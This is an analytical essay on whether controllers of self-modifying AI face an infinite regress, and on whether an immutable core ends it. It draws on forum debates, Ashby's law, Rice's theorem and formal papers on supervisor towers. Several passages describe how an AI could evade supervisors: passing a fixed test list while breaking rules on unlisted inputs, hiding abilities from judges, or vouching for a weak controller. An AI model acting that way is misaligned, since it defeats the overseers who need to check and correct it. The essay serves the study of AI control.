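# Who corrects the controller? The infinite regress objection to controlling advanced AI, and whether an immutable core answers it

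## What a controller does, and where the dispute comes from

The control problem in AI safety is how to keep an AI system's behaviour within acceptable bounds once the system can outthink the people responsible for it. The problem gets harder if the system can also modify itself, because the system running today may differ from the one engineers tested last month. One proposal is to attach a controller, which is a part of the system or a separate system that observes the AI, compares what it finds with some standard, and acts to correct the difference. The AI being controlled is called the controlled system.

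The regress objection is that a controller is also a machine that can err, so if it needs a second controller to correct it, the second will need a third, and so on without end. The main reply is an immutable core, a controller whose program and standard neither it nor the controlled system can change after launch, with redundant copies to keep it working. Whether this reply succeeds depends a good deal on the kind of error, so it helps to look closely at what a controller does.

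### One turn of the loop

A thermostat set to 20 °C is a simple controller. Suppose its sensor reads 18 °C. The thermostat uses that one reading as the temperature of the whole room, which is a very crude model because some spots are warmer or colder than others. It then compares the reading with 20 °C, its reference. A reference is the standard that determines what counts as an error. The room is two degrees too cold, so the thermostat switches the heating on. A few minutes later the sensor reads 19 °C, and the loop runs again.

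A thermostat responds to the temperature it measures, so it needs no forecast of the weather and no list of who might open a window. If somebody opens one, the next reading is lower and the heating stays on longer. Feedback lets a simple device hold a quantity steady against disturbances its designer never thought of, provided they affect the reading and the device has enough power to counter them.

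According to *Limits to Control*, a topic page on the Effective Altruism Forum about whether anyone can control advanced AI at all, system A controls system B if A can influence B to reach the subset of possible states that A aims for. For the thermostat, the possible states are the temperatures the room could have, and the subset is a narrow band around 20 degrees. To control an AI, according to the same page, the controller has to detect the AI's effects, model them, simulate where they lead, measure how far they stray from the reference, and then correct them in the world.

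Suppose an AI runs a region's electricity grid and rewrites parts of its own code whenever it finds an improvement. Now it proposes a new version of the module that forecasts demand.

- The controller reads the proposed code (it senses).
- It works out what the new module does and which other modules depend on it (it models).
- It runs a simulated grid with the new module through ten thousand past days.
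- It compares the results with its reference, which might be a set of rules: the grid's frequency stays within limits, hospitals keep their power, the operators' shutdown command always works.
- It blocks the change if the simulation breaks a rule, and otherwise lets it through (it acts).
- It watches the live grid and rolls the change back if the readings drift out of bounds (it senses again).

Each of these steps is harder than the thermostat's version. The controller has to check code, while the thermostat only reads a number. The ten thousand past days may not include an evening when every electric car in the region starts charging at once, and the people who wrote the rules probably left things out. The AI also differs in kind from the heating, because switching on the heating does not change how it works, whereas tomorrow's proposal will come from an AI that today's change has altered.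 A controller that checked the old AI well may therefore check the new one badly, even if no component has broken.

### Physical faults and design errors

A physical fault occurs when the running controller departs from its design. For example, a wire corrodes, a chip fails, or a cosmic ray flips one bit in memory and changes the stored target from 20 to 52. A design error is a mistake in the controller's program or its reference, present even when the controller runs exactly as designed. For example, a programmer might mistake a Fahrenheit sensor for a Celsius one. When the room is at 18 °C, the sensor reports 64, the program treats this as 64 °C, and the heating never comes on. Or the programmer might get the code right but the reference wrong, so the thermostat keeps the hall at 20 °C while the person who needs the warmth sleeps upstairs.

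Comparing the running machine with its blueprint distinguishes physical faults from design errors. If the blueprint has 20 and the memory has 52, anyone who can see both can find the fault without an opinion about how warm a room should be. This comparison can't reveal the Fahrenheit mistake, because the blueprint contains it too. To catch it, someone has to know something that isn't in the blueprint, such as how the sensor works or what the heating is for. A wrong reference can be either kind of error. A target of 52 makes the room equally hot whatever its source, but it is a physical fault if it came from a flipped bit and a design error if an engineer typed it in.

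In the grid example, a dead processor inside the controller is a physical fault. A rulebook that doesn't cover mass car charging is a design error, and so is a simulator built on the assumption that forecasts never affect demand.

### The argument behind the dispute

The dispute over whether controllers can correct themselves grew out of a broader argument by Forrest Landry and Remmelt Ellen that no controller can keep self-sustaining machinery safe in the long run. Landry is a philosopher and engineer. According to the profile *Forrest Landry*, he is a third-generation woodworker who founded Magic Flight, a maker of portable vaporizers, wrote a book called *An Immanent Metaphysics*, and worked on large software systems for clients including the FBI and the Library of Congress. Ellen credits Landry with the technical reasoning and has spent years explaining it to AI safety researchers, many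 of whom found it hard to follow.

Substrate-needs convergence is the claim that machinery able to maintain and reproduce itself will undergo selection, as living things do, and that this selection will push it, in a way no controller can prevent, towards conditions that suit machines and kill people. A substrate is the material a system is made of, which for machines is silicon and metal. *Limits to Control* defines a fully autonomous AI as any assembly of artificial parts that keeps learning new functions and maintaining itself without help from humans or other organic life. It uses "safe" in a minimal sense, meaning that the AI's operations leave the environment within the range that humans need to survive. "Long term" means for ever in theory and hundreds of years in practice.

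The most readable version of the argument is Will Petillo's *What if Alignment is Not Enough?* (2024), which Ellen helped edit for accuracy. Petillo leads the onboarding team at PauseAI, a grassroots movement to pause the development of frontier models, according to the Into AI Safety podcast interview *Getting Into PauseAI w/ Will Petillo*. In the post he takes no position on whether the argument is true, but he says he became less sceptical as he came to understand it.

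"Alignment" in the title means building an AI so that what it wants is compatible with what humans want. Petillo grants, for the sake of argument, that somebody has managed this, and asks whether the AI would stay that way. His subject is artificial superintelligence (ASI), by which he means an AI powerful enough to shape world events and maintain itself. The chain has nine points, here in paraphrase:

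1. No system, however intelligent, can completely sense, model, simulate, evaluate and act on the world around it.
2. Machinery that modifies itself, through repair, upgrades or replication, will have effects that even the ASI cannot foresee.
3. Among those effects, some newly learned or newly built subsystems will favour growth more than the ASI intended.
4. Selection favours such subsystems over the ones that serve the original goals.
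5. Protecting the original goals against this pressure takes more control than any system of any type can have.
6. Over time, whatever best serves the subsystems' own needs therefore crowds out everything else.
7. Digital machines and biological life need incompatible physical conditions.
8. Self-sustaining machines have a competitive advantage over biological life.
9. So the ASI eventually gives way to the pressure to expand and, over the long term, destroys all biological life as a side effect, whatever values it started with.

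No step in the chain requires the ASI to turn malicious. Some components happen to have effects that help them persist and multiply, so they become more common. Petillo compares this to cancer. The immune system suppresses most cells that turn cancerous, but occasionally one resists and kills the host. He leaves open whether an ASI would do better than an immune system because it is clever, or worse because it is much bigger and more complicated. The analogy does little more than illustrate the mechanism.

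He also names sources of the variation, including cosmic rays that flip bits, code that the system learns from its inputs, changes in how hardware is put together, and new connections between existing parts. Only the bit flip is clearly a physical fault. Newly learned code can run perfectly and still do harm. If the controller lets it through because nothing in the reference covers that harm, the error is in the controller's design, and there is no broken part to repair.

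### The fifth point

Both camps regard point 5 as decisive. The first commenters under the post call it the main crux, and someone defending the argument in a long reply agrees. Almost everyone accepts that some errors are inevitable, which is roughly the claim of points 1 and 2. But if the ASI can keep finding and removing the subsystems that go astray, the problems described in points 3 and 4 are only a nuisance, and the conclusion doesn't follow.

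Petillo illustrates the point with two physical systems and does not try to prove it. In a box of gas, the atoms move chaotically but their motions average out, so a physicist can predict the pressure without tracking any single atom. When three bodies orbit one another in space, small errors in the starting measurements grow exponentially and the forecast soon becomes useless. If an error grows tenfold every year, making the starting measurements a thousand times more precise adds only three years of useful prediction. Petillo asks which of these systems the world resembles when an ASI acts on it.

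The question is fair, but it bears more directly on forecasting than on control. A thermostat works without predicting the weather because it measures the temperature again every few minutes, and a controller for an AI can also keep measuring. For the three-body picture to support point 5, the sensors would have to miss the errors, or the errors would have to do irreversible damage before the next measurement. Some errors surely are like that, but the two sides disagree about how many there are and whether they accumulate. One critic under the post argued that people already run complicated systems with very low failure rates by staying well within their limits and paying for backups, and that an ASI ought to be better at this than we are.

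Some proponents hold that a proof exists. A reader who asked for a link to it received a long explanation of why outsiders would struggle to recognise the proof as one, along with a plea for patience. The explanation may be sincere, and unfamiliar proofs do take time to absorb, but point 5 remains a conjecture for anyone who has only the published summary.

Petillo later boiled the disagreement down to a formula, which appears in *All of WillPetillo's Comments + Replies*, his comment history on the discussion forum LessWrong. Let x be the AI's capability and y its effect on the world, with positive numbers good:

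y = xᵃ − xᵇ

Here a is the rate at which the control system's power scales with capability, and b is the rate at which the surface it has to control scales. If b is larger than a, y is negative for every x above 1 and keeps falling as x grows. With a = 1 and b = 2, a weak AI at x = 0.5 does a little good (y = 0.25), and a stronger one at x = 3 does considerable harm (y = −6). If a is larger than b, y is positive for every x above 1 and rises with capability. Petillo gives no values for a or b, so the formula shows what the disagreement is about but doesn't settle it.

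The other person in that exchange, a commenter called Dakara, accepted much of the chain for the sake of argument but answered that a superintelligence could protect its values with a hundred or more redundant layers of defence, each replaceable when it fails. (Landry's side grants that redundancy fixes flipped bits but doubts that it works at higher levels of description.) Petillo replied by distinguishing the environment, the AI and the AI's control system, and insisted that the control system has to keep up with the other two. They ended on good terms, both treating the relative strength of the safeguards and the pressures on them as something to investigate.

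### A narrower question

The regress objection assumes far less than this. *Substrate Needs Convergence*, Petillo's introduction to his series of posts, restricts the theory to AI comprehensive enough to form a self-sufficient machine ecosystem, and concludes that the only safe course is not to build one. The regress objection assumes only that a controller can err and that something has to correct it when it does. It doesn't depend on an ecosystem, selection, a clash between silicon and biology, or a span of centuries, so it applies to the grid controller in its first week as much as to a machine civilisation in its third century.

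So we can judge the regress objection without first deciding about substrate-needs convergence. Someone who rejects point 7 because they think machines and living things could coexist still has to explain who corrects the controller. Point 5 concerns how much control there is as well as how reliable it is, and a completely reliable controller can still be too weak, like a flawless thermostat connected to a heater too small for the house. A good answer to the regress would therefore not be enough to refute Landry and Ellen.

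## The regress argument, step by step

The exchanges under Petillo's post contain pieces of the regress objection but no numbered version, so the steps below are a reconstruction. They start with one controller, such as the one that checks the grid AI's proposed code, and rest on four assumptions.

1. Whatever can err needs a corrector.
2. A corrector is a different thing from what it corrects.
3. Every corrector can err.
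4. Correction runs one way. If B stands above A in the chain, directly or with others in between, then A doesn't also stand above B.

The grid controller, C1, can err, so it needs a corrector, which has to be something else, C2. C2 can err as well, so it needs a corrector too. With only the first three premises, the regress would stop here, because C1 and C2 could correct each other. Premise 4 rules that out, so C2 needs a new corrector, C3, which needs C4, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Infinite Regress Arguments* derives an endless series of causes in the same way. "Every event has an earlier cause" produces a new event each time only if no event can come before itself, either directly or through a chain of other events.

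Nobody can build infinitely many controllers. In any finite set that obeys premise 4, at least one controller has no controller above it. That controller can err, and nothing corrects it, so premise 1 fails. This reasoning is sound, but we can't infer from the premises how often the uncorrected controller errs or how much damage results.

### Where the pieces come from

The slogan is older than the dispute with Landry and Ellen. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* (2016) applies it to mathematics, where our trust in a formal proof is only as strong as our trust in whatever checked it, and the checker needs checking in turn. *A logical alarm for misaligned binary classifiers* (2024) raises the prospect of "supervisors that supervise supervisors" for AI systems that evaluate one another. It traces the problem to epistemology (the theory of knowledge) and to economics, where anyone who hires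 an agent has to find a way to monitor them.

Landry comes close to the slogan in a reply under Petillo's post, where he writes that "stacking control process on control process at however many meta levels" doesn't solve the problem, but his reason is different. He argues that every controller works from a simplified model of the world, and somebody has to decide what the model can safely leave out. If that decision is wrong, a further controller built on it will be wrong in the same place. He points to Boeing, which lost a door from an aircraft in flight even though two earlier crashes had led to tighter controls. Landry imagines one worker who forgets the bolts because of a badly timed text message, and another who skips the inspection after a bad conversation with his girlfriend.

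Landry worries that the hundredth layer may have the same blind spot as the first. This is a worry about design errors and common-cause failure (one cause that makes several layers fail together), and it doesn't depend on the claim that each layer requires another. A complete answer to the numbered argument could therefore leave it unaddressed.

### Three ways out

The ancient sceptic Sextus Empiricus is an early source for the same difficulty about beliefs. If a belief needs a reason, and that reason needs another, then the reasons either go on for ever, circle back to the start, or stop somewhere. Philosophers have defended all three options, as infinitism, coherentism and foundationalism respectively. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, foundationalism has usually been the default and infinitism has often not been considered. Each option has a counterpart for controllers.

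**An endless chain.** Engineers cannot build an infinite stack of machines, but they could keep extending a finite one. They could check this year's grid controller with one they build next year, check that one with another the year after, and so on. Aristotle allowed series of this kind, which can always get longer but are never complete. But the grid has to run in the meantime, and at every stage the newest controller has no controller above it to correct it.

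**A circle.** This drops premise 4. Dakara, the commenter who proposed a hundred layers of defence, also described a design with "protectors" that keep the AI's values fixed and "monitors" that watch the protectors and one another. When a monitor detects a malfunction, the monitors vote on the repair, so half of them have to fail at once before a fault can do damage. (The economist Leonid Hurwicz considered a similar circle of human guardians.)

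Coherentists such as Laurence BonJour hold that justification belongs first to a whole system of beliefs, and that individual beliefs are justified by being part of it. This is subtler than saying that two beliefs can justify each other, which looks circular. Dakara's monitors fit this picture quite well, since their reliability comes from the group and nobody has to trust any particular monitor.

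But the group is reliable only if its members make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which deals with AI models that write, defend and test software, concludes that a closed loop of models certifying models loses the independence that makes checking informative. The organisational measures of independence in existing standards don't detect the loss. The paper proposes mixing different kinds of checkers, above all deterministic ones, and measuring their independence instead of assuming it. For example, a short program could recalculate whether the grid's frequency stayed within limits, and its answer wouldn't depend on how persuasive the AI's explanation was. Such a group can do a lot of the checking, but the paper still withholds some powers from the machines, including authority over what the system is for and the power to stop it.

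There are two ways to stop the regress. One is to deny premise 3 and say that some corrector cannot err, which is a strong claim about any machine or person. The other is to deny premise 1 and accept that something fallible will go uncorrected, on the grounds that it is good enough.

*The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) puts the stopping point, or anchor, in human judgment. Designers can supply that judgment beforehand, and a verifier or an institution's procedures can take over the operator's role, so the anchor doesn't have to be a person supervising the running system. In the grid example, the anchor might be an operator watching a screen tonight, the engineers who wrote the rulebook two years ago, or a regulator's approval process. An immutable core is an anchor set at design time, because people make their judgments before launch and the machine then follows them.

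### When a regress is vicious

Some infinite chains are harmless. Every natural number has a successor, which has its own successor, and this causes no problem in arithmetic. According to *Viciousness And Actual Infinity In Aristotle's Infinite Regress Arguments* (1998), a regress is vicious if it entails a false statement or an unacceptable consequence. A regress that requires an infinite stack of physical controllers is therefore vicious, because no such stack exists. The harder case is a chain that could exist but might not do what we wanted it to do.

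The encyclopedia illustrates this with a borrowed bag of sugar. Anne borrows the bag from Breanna, who borrowed it from Craig, who borrowed it from Devi. If the chain stops with Devi, the sugar came from her and she is now a bag short. But if the chain never stops, Anne has a bag of sugar and nobody is short of one, so the sugar has come from nowhere. Leibniz similarly thought that if everything gets its reality from its parts, and those parts from further parts without end, there would be no reality to pass on.

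Ricki Bliss, a philosopher who works on these chains, replies that they can still explain something. Each borrower has sugar because the previous owner lent it. The chain doesn't explain why there is any sugar in it at all, but in her view that makes it vicious only if we wanted that explanation. Graham Priest makes the point with a row of objects, each of which becomes active only if its neighbour activates it. The whole row could be active or passive, and nothing inside the row determines which.

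The row example also applies to controllers. Suppose each controller is sound exactly when the one above it is sound. An endless row of certificates is then consistent with every controller being sound, but also with every controller being defective.

Bob Hale, writing about necessary truths, distinguished two kinds of explanation, which helps decide which regresses work like the sugar. An explanation is transmissive if whatever does the explaining must itself have the feature we want to explain. For example, to prove that a statement is necessarily true by deducing it from another, we have to know that the other is necessarily true as well. An explanation is non-transmissive if whatever does the explaining may have the feature but doesn't rely on it. Peter Klein uses this second kind to defend endless chains of reasons. He argues that one claim can support another by making it more probable,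 whether or not anybody has justified the first claim.

### Repair and certification

"Who corrects the controller?" can mean either who repairs its faults or who certifies that it was right to begin with. The regress affects these two questions very differently.

When a flipped bit changes a frequency limit stored in the grid controller, a second controller repairs it by comparing the memory with the blueprint and restoring the right number. This works if the second controller is running properly at that moment, whether or not a third controller has inspected it or even exists. In Hale's terms, the explanation is non-transmissive, because a corrector has to work but doesn't have to be corrected itself. If the second controller is down, the fault stays, and engineers can try to estimate that risk.

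A certificate from an incompetent inspector is worth little. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) models this problem by describing each agent in terms of the situations it cannot tell apart. One agent is "sharper" than another if it makes every distinction the other makes, and more. To certify that an evaluator is sharp enough, we would need a still sharper evaluator, whose own adequacy nobody has certified. If there are finitely many situations, the chain of ever sharper evaluators is also finite, so the paper says the failure is "not length but grounding".

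It also works out how much a weaker agent can learn about a stronger one. Suppose a colour-blind man hands a friend two balls that look identical to him. If she keeps calling the same ball red and the other green after he shuffles them behind his back, he learns that she can see a difference he can't, but not that the ball she calls red is red. If she chooses to give both balls the same name, he can't even confirm that her eyes are better than his. People who have to certify a controller that perceives more than they do are in his position.

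Certification doesn't have to be all or nothing, though. Suppose that 99% of the controllers a good inspector passes are sound, and that the figure for a bad inspector is 90%, because most controllers leave the factory in working order anyway. If s is the probability that the inspector is good, the probability that a controller is sound once it has passed is

0.9 + 0.09s

If we know nothing about the inspector, the answer is between 90% and 99%. If somebody vets the inspector on the same terms, the range shrinks to between 98.1% and 98.9%, and with one more link to between 98.83% and 98.90%. Each added link makes the answer depend less on whether we trust the person at the far end of the chain.

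Now suppose a bad inspector never passes a sound controller. The formula becomes 0.99s, so each extra link multiplies the probability by 0.99. After a hundred links it is below 37%, even if the last inspector is perfect. This is the sugar case, where a controller can be sound only if every inspector above it is sound.

So a long chain of fallible inspectors can support a definite and fairly high degree of confidence, provided each one adds some evidence of its own. But the figures of 99% and 90% are inputs to the calculation, so it can't be used to justify them. The demand for grounding now applies to those figures instead of the last inspector.

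### The arithmetic of a finite chain

The same reasoning applies to repair. If each layer of correctors independently misses 10% of errors, two layers miss 1%, three miss 0.1%, and six miss one in a million. With n layers, the chance that an error gets through is 0.1ⁿ, which never reaches zero. *Verifier Theory and Unverifiability* similarly concludes that chains of verifiers raise the probability of correctness but never make it 100%.

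It looks as though we should simply keep adding layers. But correctors also do harm. A grid controller might mistake a good update for a bad one and roll it back during a heatwave, leaving a city without power. Suppose each layer causes a harm of this kind with probability 0.001. The total risk is then roughly

0.1ⁿ + 0.001n

| Layers | Error gets through | Harm from the layers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
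| 1 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.101 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.0001 | 0.004 | 0.0041 |
| 5 | 0.00001 | 0.005 | 0.00501 |
| 6 | 0.000001 | 0.006 | 0.006001 |

Total risk is lowest with three layers, by a small margin. A fourth layer cuts the chance of a missed error by 0.0009 but adds a risk of 0.001 of its own. By the sixth layer, almost all of the remaining risk comes from the correctors themselves.

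The best number of layers depends on the inputs. If an error is present only one time in a hundred, the first term shrinks to 0.01 × 0.1ⁿ and a single layer is best, with a total risk of 0.002. If engineers can reduce each layer's own harm to one in a million, six layers are best when an error is present, and the total risk is seven in a million. Beyond a certain point, adding correctors no longer helps, though improving them does. The multiplication also assumes that the layers fail independently, which Landry's Boeing example casts doubt on.

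The regress therefore rules out certainty. If premise 1 means that no error may ever go uncorrected, no finite chain satisfies it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) has a similar theorem, that no finite tower of supervisors yields a certified guarantee. But if the demand is for a risk below some stated figure, the regress doesn't show that a finite chain must fail. Whether it fails depends on the figure, the miss rates and how independent the layers are. People who fly accept this kind of argument, since nobody has certified the certifiers of aircraft all the way up.

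### Low compared with what?

Dakara thought that proponents of substrate-needs convergence were asking for too much. He argued that nothing anyone can build prevents all the harm its own existence might cause, so it is trivial that a superintelligence wouldn't either. On his view, the fair comparison is between humanity's risk with and without the AI. A bioterrorist whom an aligned superintelligence fails to stop might well have succeeded in a world without one, and probably more easily. If humanity would die out in 50 years without the AI and in a trillion years with it, then alignment was enough in the sense that matters, even though the AI eventually failed.

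Suppose, for illustration, that humanity runs a 10% risk of extinction over the next century without the AI, and that the AI would reduce the risk from all other causes to 2%. The AI then improves humanity's odds of survival if its own chance of killing everyone is below about 8%. That is a very lenient standard for a controller, and it depends on the 10% figure, which people disagree about widely.

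Landry denied asking for certainty and complained that Dakara had slipped the words "100%" and "all" into a summary of his view. His claim is that a superintelligence cannot predict some very important things, such as whether its own existence will wipe out humanity over the next few hundred years. This is a fair correction. If he is right, the miss rate for such errors is close to 1, and stacking layers achieves almost nothing, because 1 multiplied by itself is still 1. The arithmetic above answers the regress objection but not this claim.

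His other reply was that with so much power, even one bad mistake could kill everyone. He compared the AI to a nuclear bomb that goes off in a city and tries to contain its own explosion because it "wants to".

Dakara's comparison has extinction on both sides, so the severity of the mistake can't settle it alone. Severity does change how we should read a small risk that we run repeatedly. If the table's total of 0.004 is the chance of catastrophe in one year and stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe in a century is about 33%. Landry thinks the danger grows the longer the machine runs. If the controller instead improves and the annual risk halves every year, the cumulative risk never exceeds 0.8%, however long the machine runs. The long-run risk therefore depends heavily on whether control gets better or worse over time, which is also the disagreement over Petillo's a and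 b.

Dakara instead proposed limiting the exposure by having an AI help humanity for 20 years and then destroy itself. At a constant risk of 0.4% a year, the total risk would be about 7.7%, which would just meet the lenient standard above. Landry doubted that the plan would work, since there might be several such AIs, or subsystems within one, that preferred to keep operating.

Miss rates are also hard to measure when a mistake is fatal. Airlines know their failure rates because aircraft have crashed and investigators have studied the wreckage. Nobody has yet lived alongside a machine like the one Landry describes, and he points out that there will be nothing to learn from until somebody has taken the risk. I find this the more persuasive half of his reply, because without measured miss rates the 10% in the arithmetic is a guess.

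Engineers could replace part of the guess with a test by planting a thousand faulty modules among the grid AI's proposals and counting how many the controller catches. If it catches 900, then 10% is a reasonable estimate of its miss rate for faults of that kind. But the test covers only faults that human engineers could invent. Landry described the same limitation when Dakara asked about a vaccine that had gone through 150 years of trials without a side effect. He replied that such trials cover only the effects somebody thought to look for, which is probably good enough for a vaccine but not for something whose power grows exponentially.

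## Must the controller be as capable as what it controls?

If a controller can be much simpler than the system it controls, the regress may end quickly. A simple controller checks the grid AI, a simpler one checks that controller, and after a step or two the last one is short enough for a person to read in full in an afternoon. But if every controller has to be as capable as the system below it, the chain never gets simpler. The controller of a superintelligence would have to be a superintelligence too, and anyone who distrusted the AI at the bottom would have the same reasons to distrust the one above it.

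### Counting responses

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby gave a simple argument that controllers do have to match, in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He used the word variety for the number of different states something can take. Suppose the grid's supply can fall short of demand by 0, 100, 200, 300, 400 or 500 megawatts. A controller that can order any of those six amounts of reserve power can always close the gap. Now suppose its only reserve is one 300-megawatt generator, so it has two responses, on and off. The best it can do is leave the generator off for the three smaller shortfalls and switch it on for the three larger ones. The remaining gap is then 0, 100 or 200 megawatts. Six disturbances and two responses have left three outcomes, and Ashby's law of requisite variety is the general rule:

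outcomes ≥ disturbances ÷ responses

To get the same outcome every time, the controller needs as many responses as there are disturbances. A superintelligence can presumably disturb the world in a vast number of ways, so its controller seems to need a vast number of responses too.

The rule assumes, though, that different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response. This is true of the generator, since with 300 megawatts switched on, a shortfall of 400 leaves a different gap from a shortfall of 500. But opening a circuit breaker has the same result, stopping the current, whether the fault comes from a fallen tree, a squirrel or a botched software update. A device with two positions can therefore deal with thousands of different faults, though doing so cuts off some customers.

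The law's requirement also depends on which outcomes count as different. If the reference allows any gap up to 200 megawatts, the single generator is enough.

A controller that can refuse any proposal from the grid AI works like a breaker, so Ashby's law doesn't require it to match the AI response for response. But refusing everything would make the AI useless, so the controller has to recognise at least some safe proposals. Computability theory limits how well any program can do that.

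### Rice's theorem

Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can solve the halting problem, which is to tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had written such a program, H. We could then write another program, D, which takes the text of a program and runs H to check whether that program stops when given its own text. If H outputs "it stops", D loops forever, and if H outputs "it doesn't", D stops. If we run D on its own text, H's output about D is wrong either way, so H can't exist.

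Henry Gordon Rice extended this in 1953 to almost everything we might want to know about a program's behaviour. His theorem covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on what a program computes, not on how it is written. No algorithm can decide such a property correctly for every program. Whether a program keeps the hospitals supplied whatever happens is one example. The theorem doesn't cover whether a program is shorter than 1,000 lines, because that depends on the text, and a checker can count the lines.

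The proof turns any perfect safety checker into a solution of the halting problem. To find out whether a program X stops on an input w, we build a grid program that first runs X on w and then, if X finishes, runs a well-behaved program that keeps the hospitals supplied. If X stops, the new program is safe. If X runs for ever, the new program never starts supplying the hospitals, and they lose power. We could therefore use the checker to decide whether X stops on w, which no program can do in every case. If doing nothing counts as safe, the proof still works when the second program is a harmful one.

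Alfonseca and colleagues used the harmful version in a 2021 paper on containing superintelligence. According to Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, they imagine an AI that can run any computation and whose code includes a routine called HarmHumans(). Deciding whether the AI will ever execute that routine is as hard as the halting problem. Haider concludes that complete containment is impossible and recommends methods that accept a small error rate.

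Landry went further in his exchange with Dakara, claiming that no program can even approximately determine whether an arbitrary program has some abstract property. Rice's theorem only rules out an algorithm that is right about every program. It still allows for an algorithm that is right about nearly all the programs people will actually write, or one that answers "safe", "unsafe" or "can't tell" and is never wrong when it answers "safe" or "unsafe".

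### A tower of supervisors

The strongest formal version of the regress is in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, by Jose Pascual Gumbau Mezquita of Universitat Jaume I in Spain. AGI usually means an AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people. Gumbau Mezquita defines it more technically as a system that is Turing-complete, meaning it can run any computation given enough time and memory, and that can modify itself without restriction.

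He treats self-modification as a rule that takes the current program and returns the next one. He then asks whether the change preserves the program's safety status, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. He makes three assumptions about the rule:

- The behaviour of the new version depends only on the behaviour of the old one.
- A program that does nothing counts as unsafe, and the rule turns it into another unsafe program.
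- The rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one.

Under these assumptions, keeping the same safety status after the change is a property that some programs have and others lack. The do-nothing program has it, and the safe program that turns unsafe lacks it. Rice's theorem then implies his Theorem 7, that no algorithm can decide for every program whether the change will preserve its safety status.

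Theorem 8 applies this result to a tower in which M₀ is the AI, M₁ supervises M₀, M₂ supervises M₁, and so on. It assumes that every supervisor is Turing-complete and modifies itself by a rule of the kind just described. Whether M₁ will still supervise correctly after its next change is then undecidable, by Theorem 7. Adding M₂ to check M₁ doesn't help, because M₂ also modifies itself, so the same question arises about it. In a finite tower, nothing supervises the top supervisor, so every certificate about M₀ depends on something uncertified. In an infinite tower, the question is undecidable at every level.

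Gumbau Mezquita argues that the AI can evade weaker supervisors. Suppose a supervisor tests the grid AI on a fixed list of a million situations. The AI's next version could behave exactly as before in all of them but break a rule in one situation that isn't on the list, so the supervisor would give both versions the same verdict. He concludes that supervisors are either too weak to detect the violation or too strong for anyone to certify.

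### Particular programs and arbitrary ones

The main weakness of this argument is that undecidability concerns infinite families of programs. No algorithm can tell for every program whether it halts, but anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" does. Similarly, engineers may be able to certify the supervisor they have built, particularly if they designed it to be easy to certify, even though no method works for every possible supervisor. Gumbau Mezquita accepts that exhaustive search can in principle settle the question for a fixed system in a fixed finite setting, but adds that the search may be hopelessly long. He gives the example of chess, which has about 10⁴⁴ positions.

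He also infers from Theorem 7 that even if we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. This doesn't follow as he states it. In his own example, "safe" means giving an answer to every input, and the rule always produces a program that answers at most one input. The next version is therefore never safe. If we know the current version is safe, we also know that the change will make it unsafe, and the undecidable part is whether the current version is safe.

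The conclusion does hold for some rules. Suppose the current version answers every query with 0 or 1, and the next version starts work only after it has found a query that the current version answers with 0. The current version is safe throughout, but no algorithm can predict for every program whether the search will succeed and the next version will start. So only some methods of self-modification make safety unpredictable, and designers have some choice of which method to use.

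Another gap is in the step from "Turing-complete" to "AGI". Ordinary programming languages are Turing-complete, and a supervisor written in one of them doesn't have to rewrite itself. If a supervisor never changes, its modification rule leaves every program unchanged, so it can't turn a safe program into an unsafe one. Theorem 8 then doesn't apply to it, and an immutable core relies on this exception.

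The evasion argument, too, depends on an unstated assumption that the supervisor judges the AI only by its outputs on a limited set of inputs. The grid controller also reads the code. Suppose the last line of a module replaces any voltage setting above 240 with 240. Anyone who reads that line knows the module will never output a setting above 240, even though there are infinitely many possible inputs and nobody has tested any of them. A hidden exception would have to appear somewhere in the code. The AI might disguise it, but a controller can refuse code it can't follow.

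### What tests alone can show

The limits are more serious for controllers that can't read or understand the code. *What Lies Beyond Perception*, by Ahmed Mahran, illustrates them with twenty worked solutions, two for each final answer from 0 to 9. One solution in each pair has valid reasoning and the other has flawed reasoning. A judge that reads only the final answers can't tell the two apart. An AI that also reads the reasoning can reply as though it didn't, and the judge won't notice. Such tests can show that an AI is able to make certain distinctions, but without its cooperation they can't show that it is unable to make others.

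Now reverse the roles, so that the party that reads only final answers is under supervision. It can expose a supervisor that confuses a 3 with an 8, but it can't check the supervisor's verdicts on the reasoning, any more than the colour-blind man could check which ball was red. Mahran concludes that a supervised party can't verify that its supervisor is adequate. This blocks one tempting way to end the regress, which is to let the AI vouch for its controller. (An AI that wanted more freedom might also vouch for a bad one.)

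The same theory implies that weak controllers can do better in combination. A second judge might read only the reasoning. Alone, it could only tell valid solutions from flawed ones. Neither judge matches the AI, but together they can tell all twenty kinds of solution apart, as the AI does. A third judge that read only the answers, like the first, would add nothing.

Telling inputs apart doesn't take much intelligence either. Mahran points out that a system that can copy its input word for word can distinguish all inputs, however little it understands them. A controller can therefore distinguish as many inputs as the AI without being as intelligent. Even so, the pair of judges can't tell an AI that is hiding an ability from one that lacks it. An AI that calls all twenty solutions valid gets the ten flawed ones wrong, whether or not it could have done better.

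### Refusing whatever comes without a proof

The controller could also leave the hard part, finding a solution, to the AI and only check the result. Factoring 8,051 by hand takes a while, but checking that 83 × 97 = 8,051 takes only a few seconds. Formal proofs are also easier to check than to find. Suppose a proof has 30 lines, and at each line there are ten plausible ways to continue. There are 10³⁰ possible sequences to search blindly, but checking the finished proof only requires confirming that each of its 30 lines follows from the earlier ones.

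George Necula and Peter Lee used this asymmetry in the 1990s to run code from untrusted sources, in a method called proof-carrying code. *Provably Safe Systems* (2023), by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, proposes the method as a basis for controlling AGI. Powerful AIs would write the programs and the proofs, and people would rely on a simple checker. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, sets out a general framework with three parts: a mathematical model of the world, a specification of what counts as safe in it, and a verifier that checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in that model.

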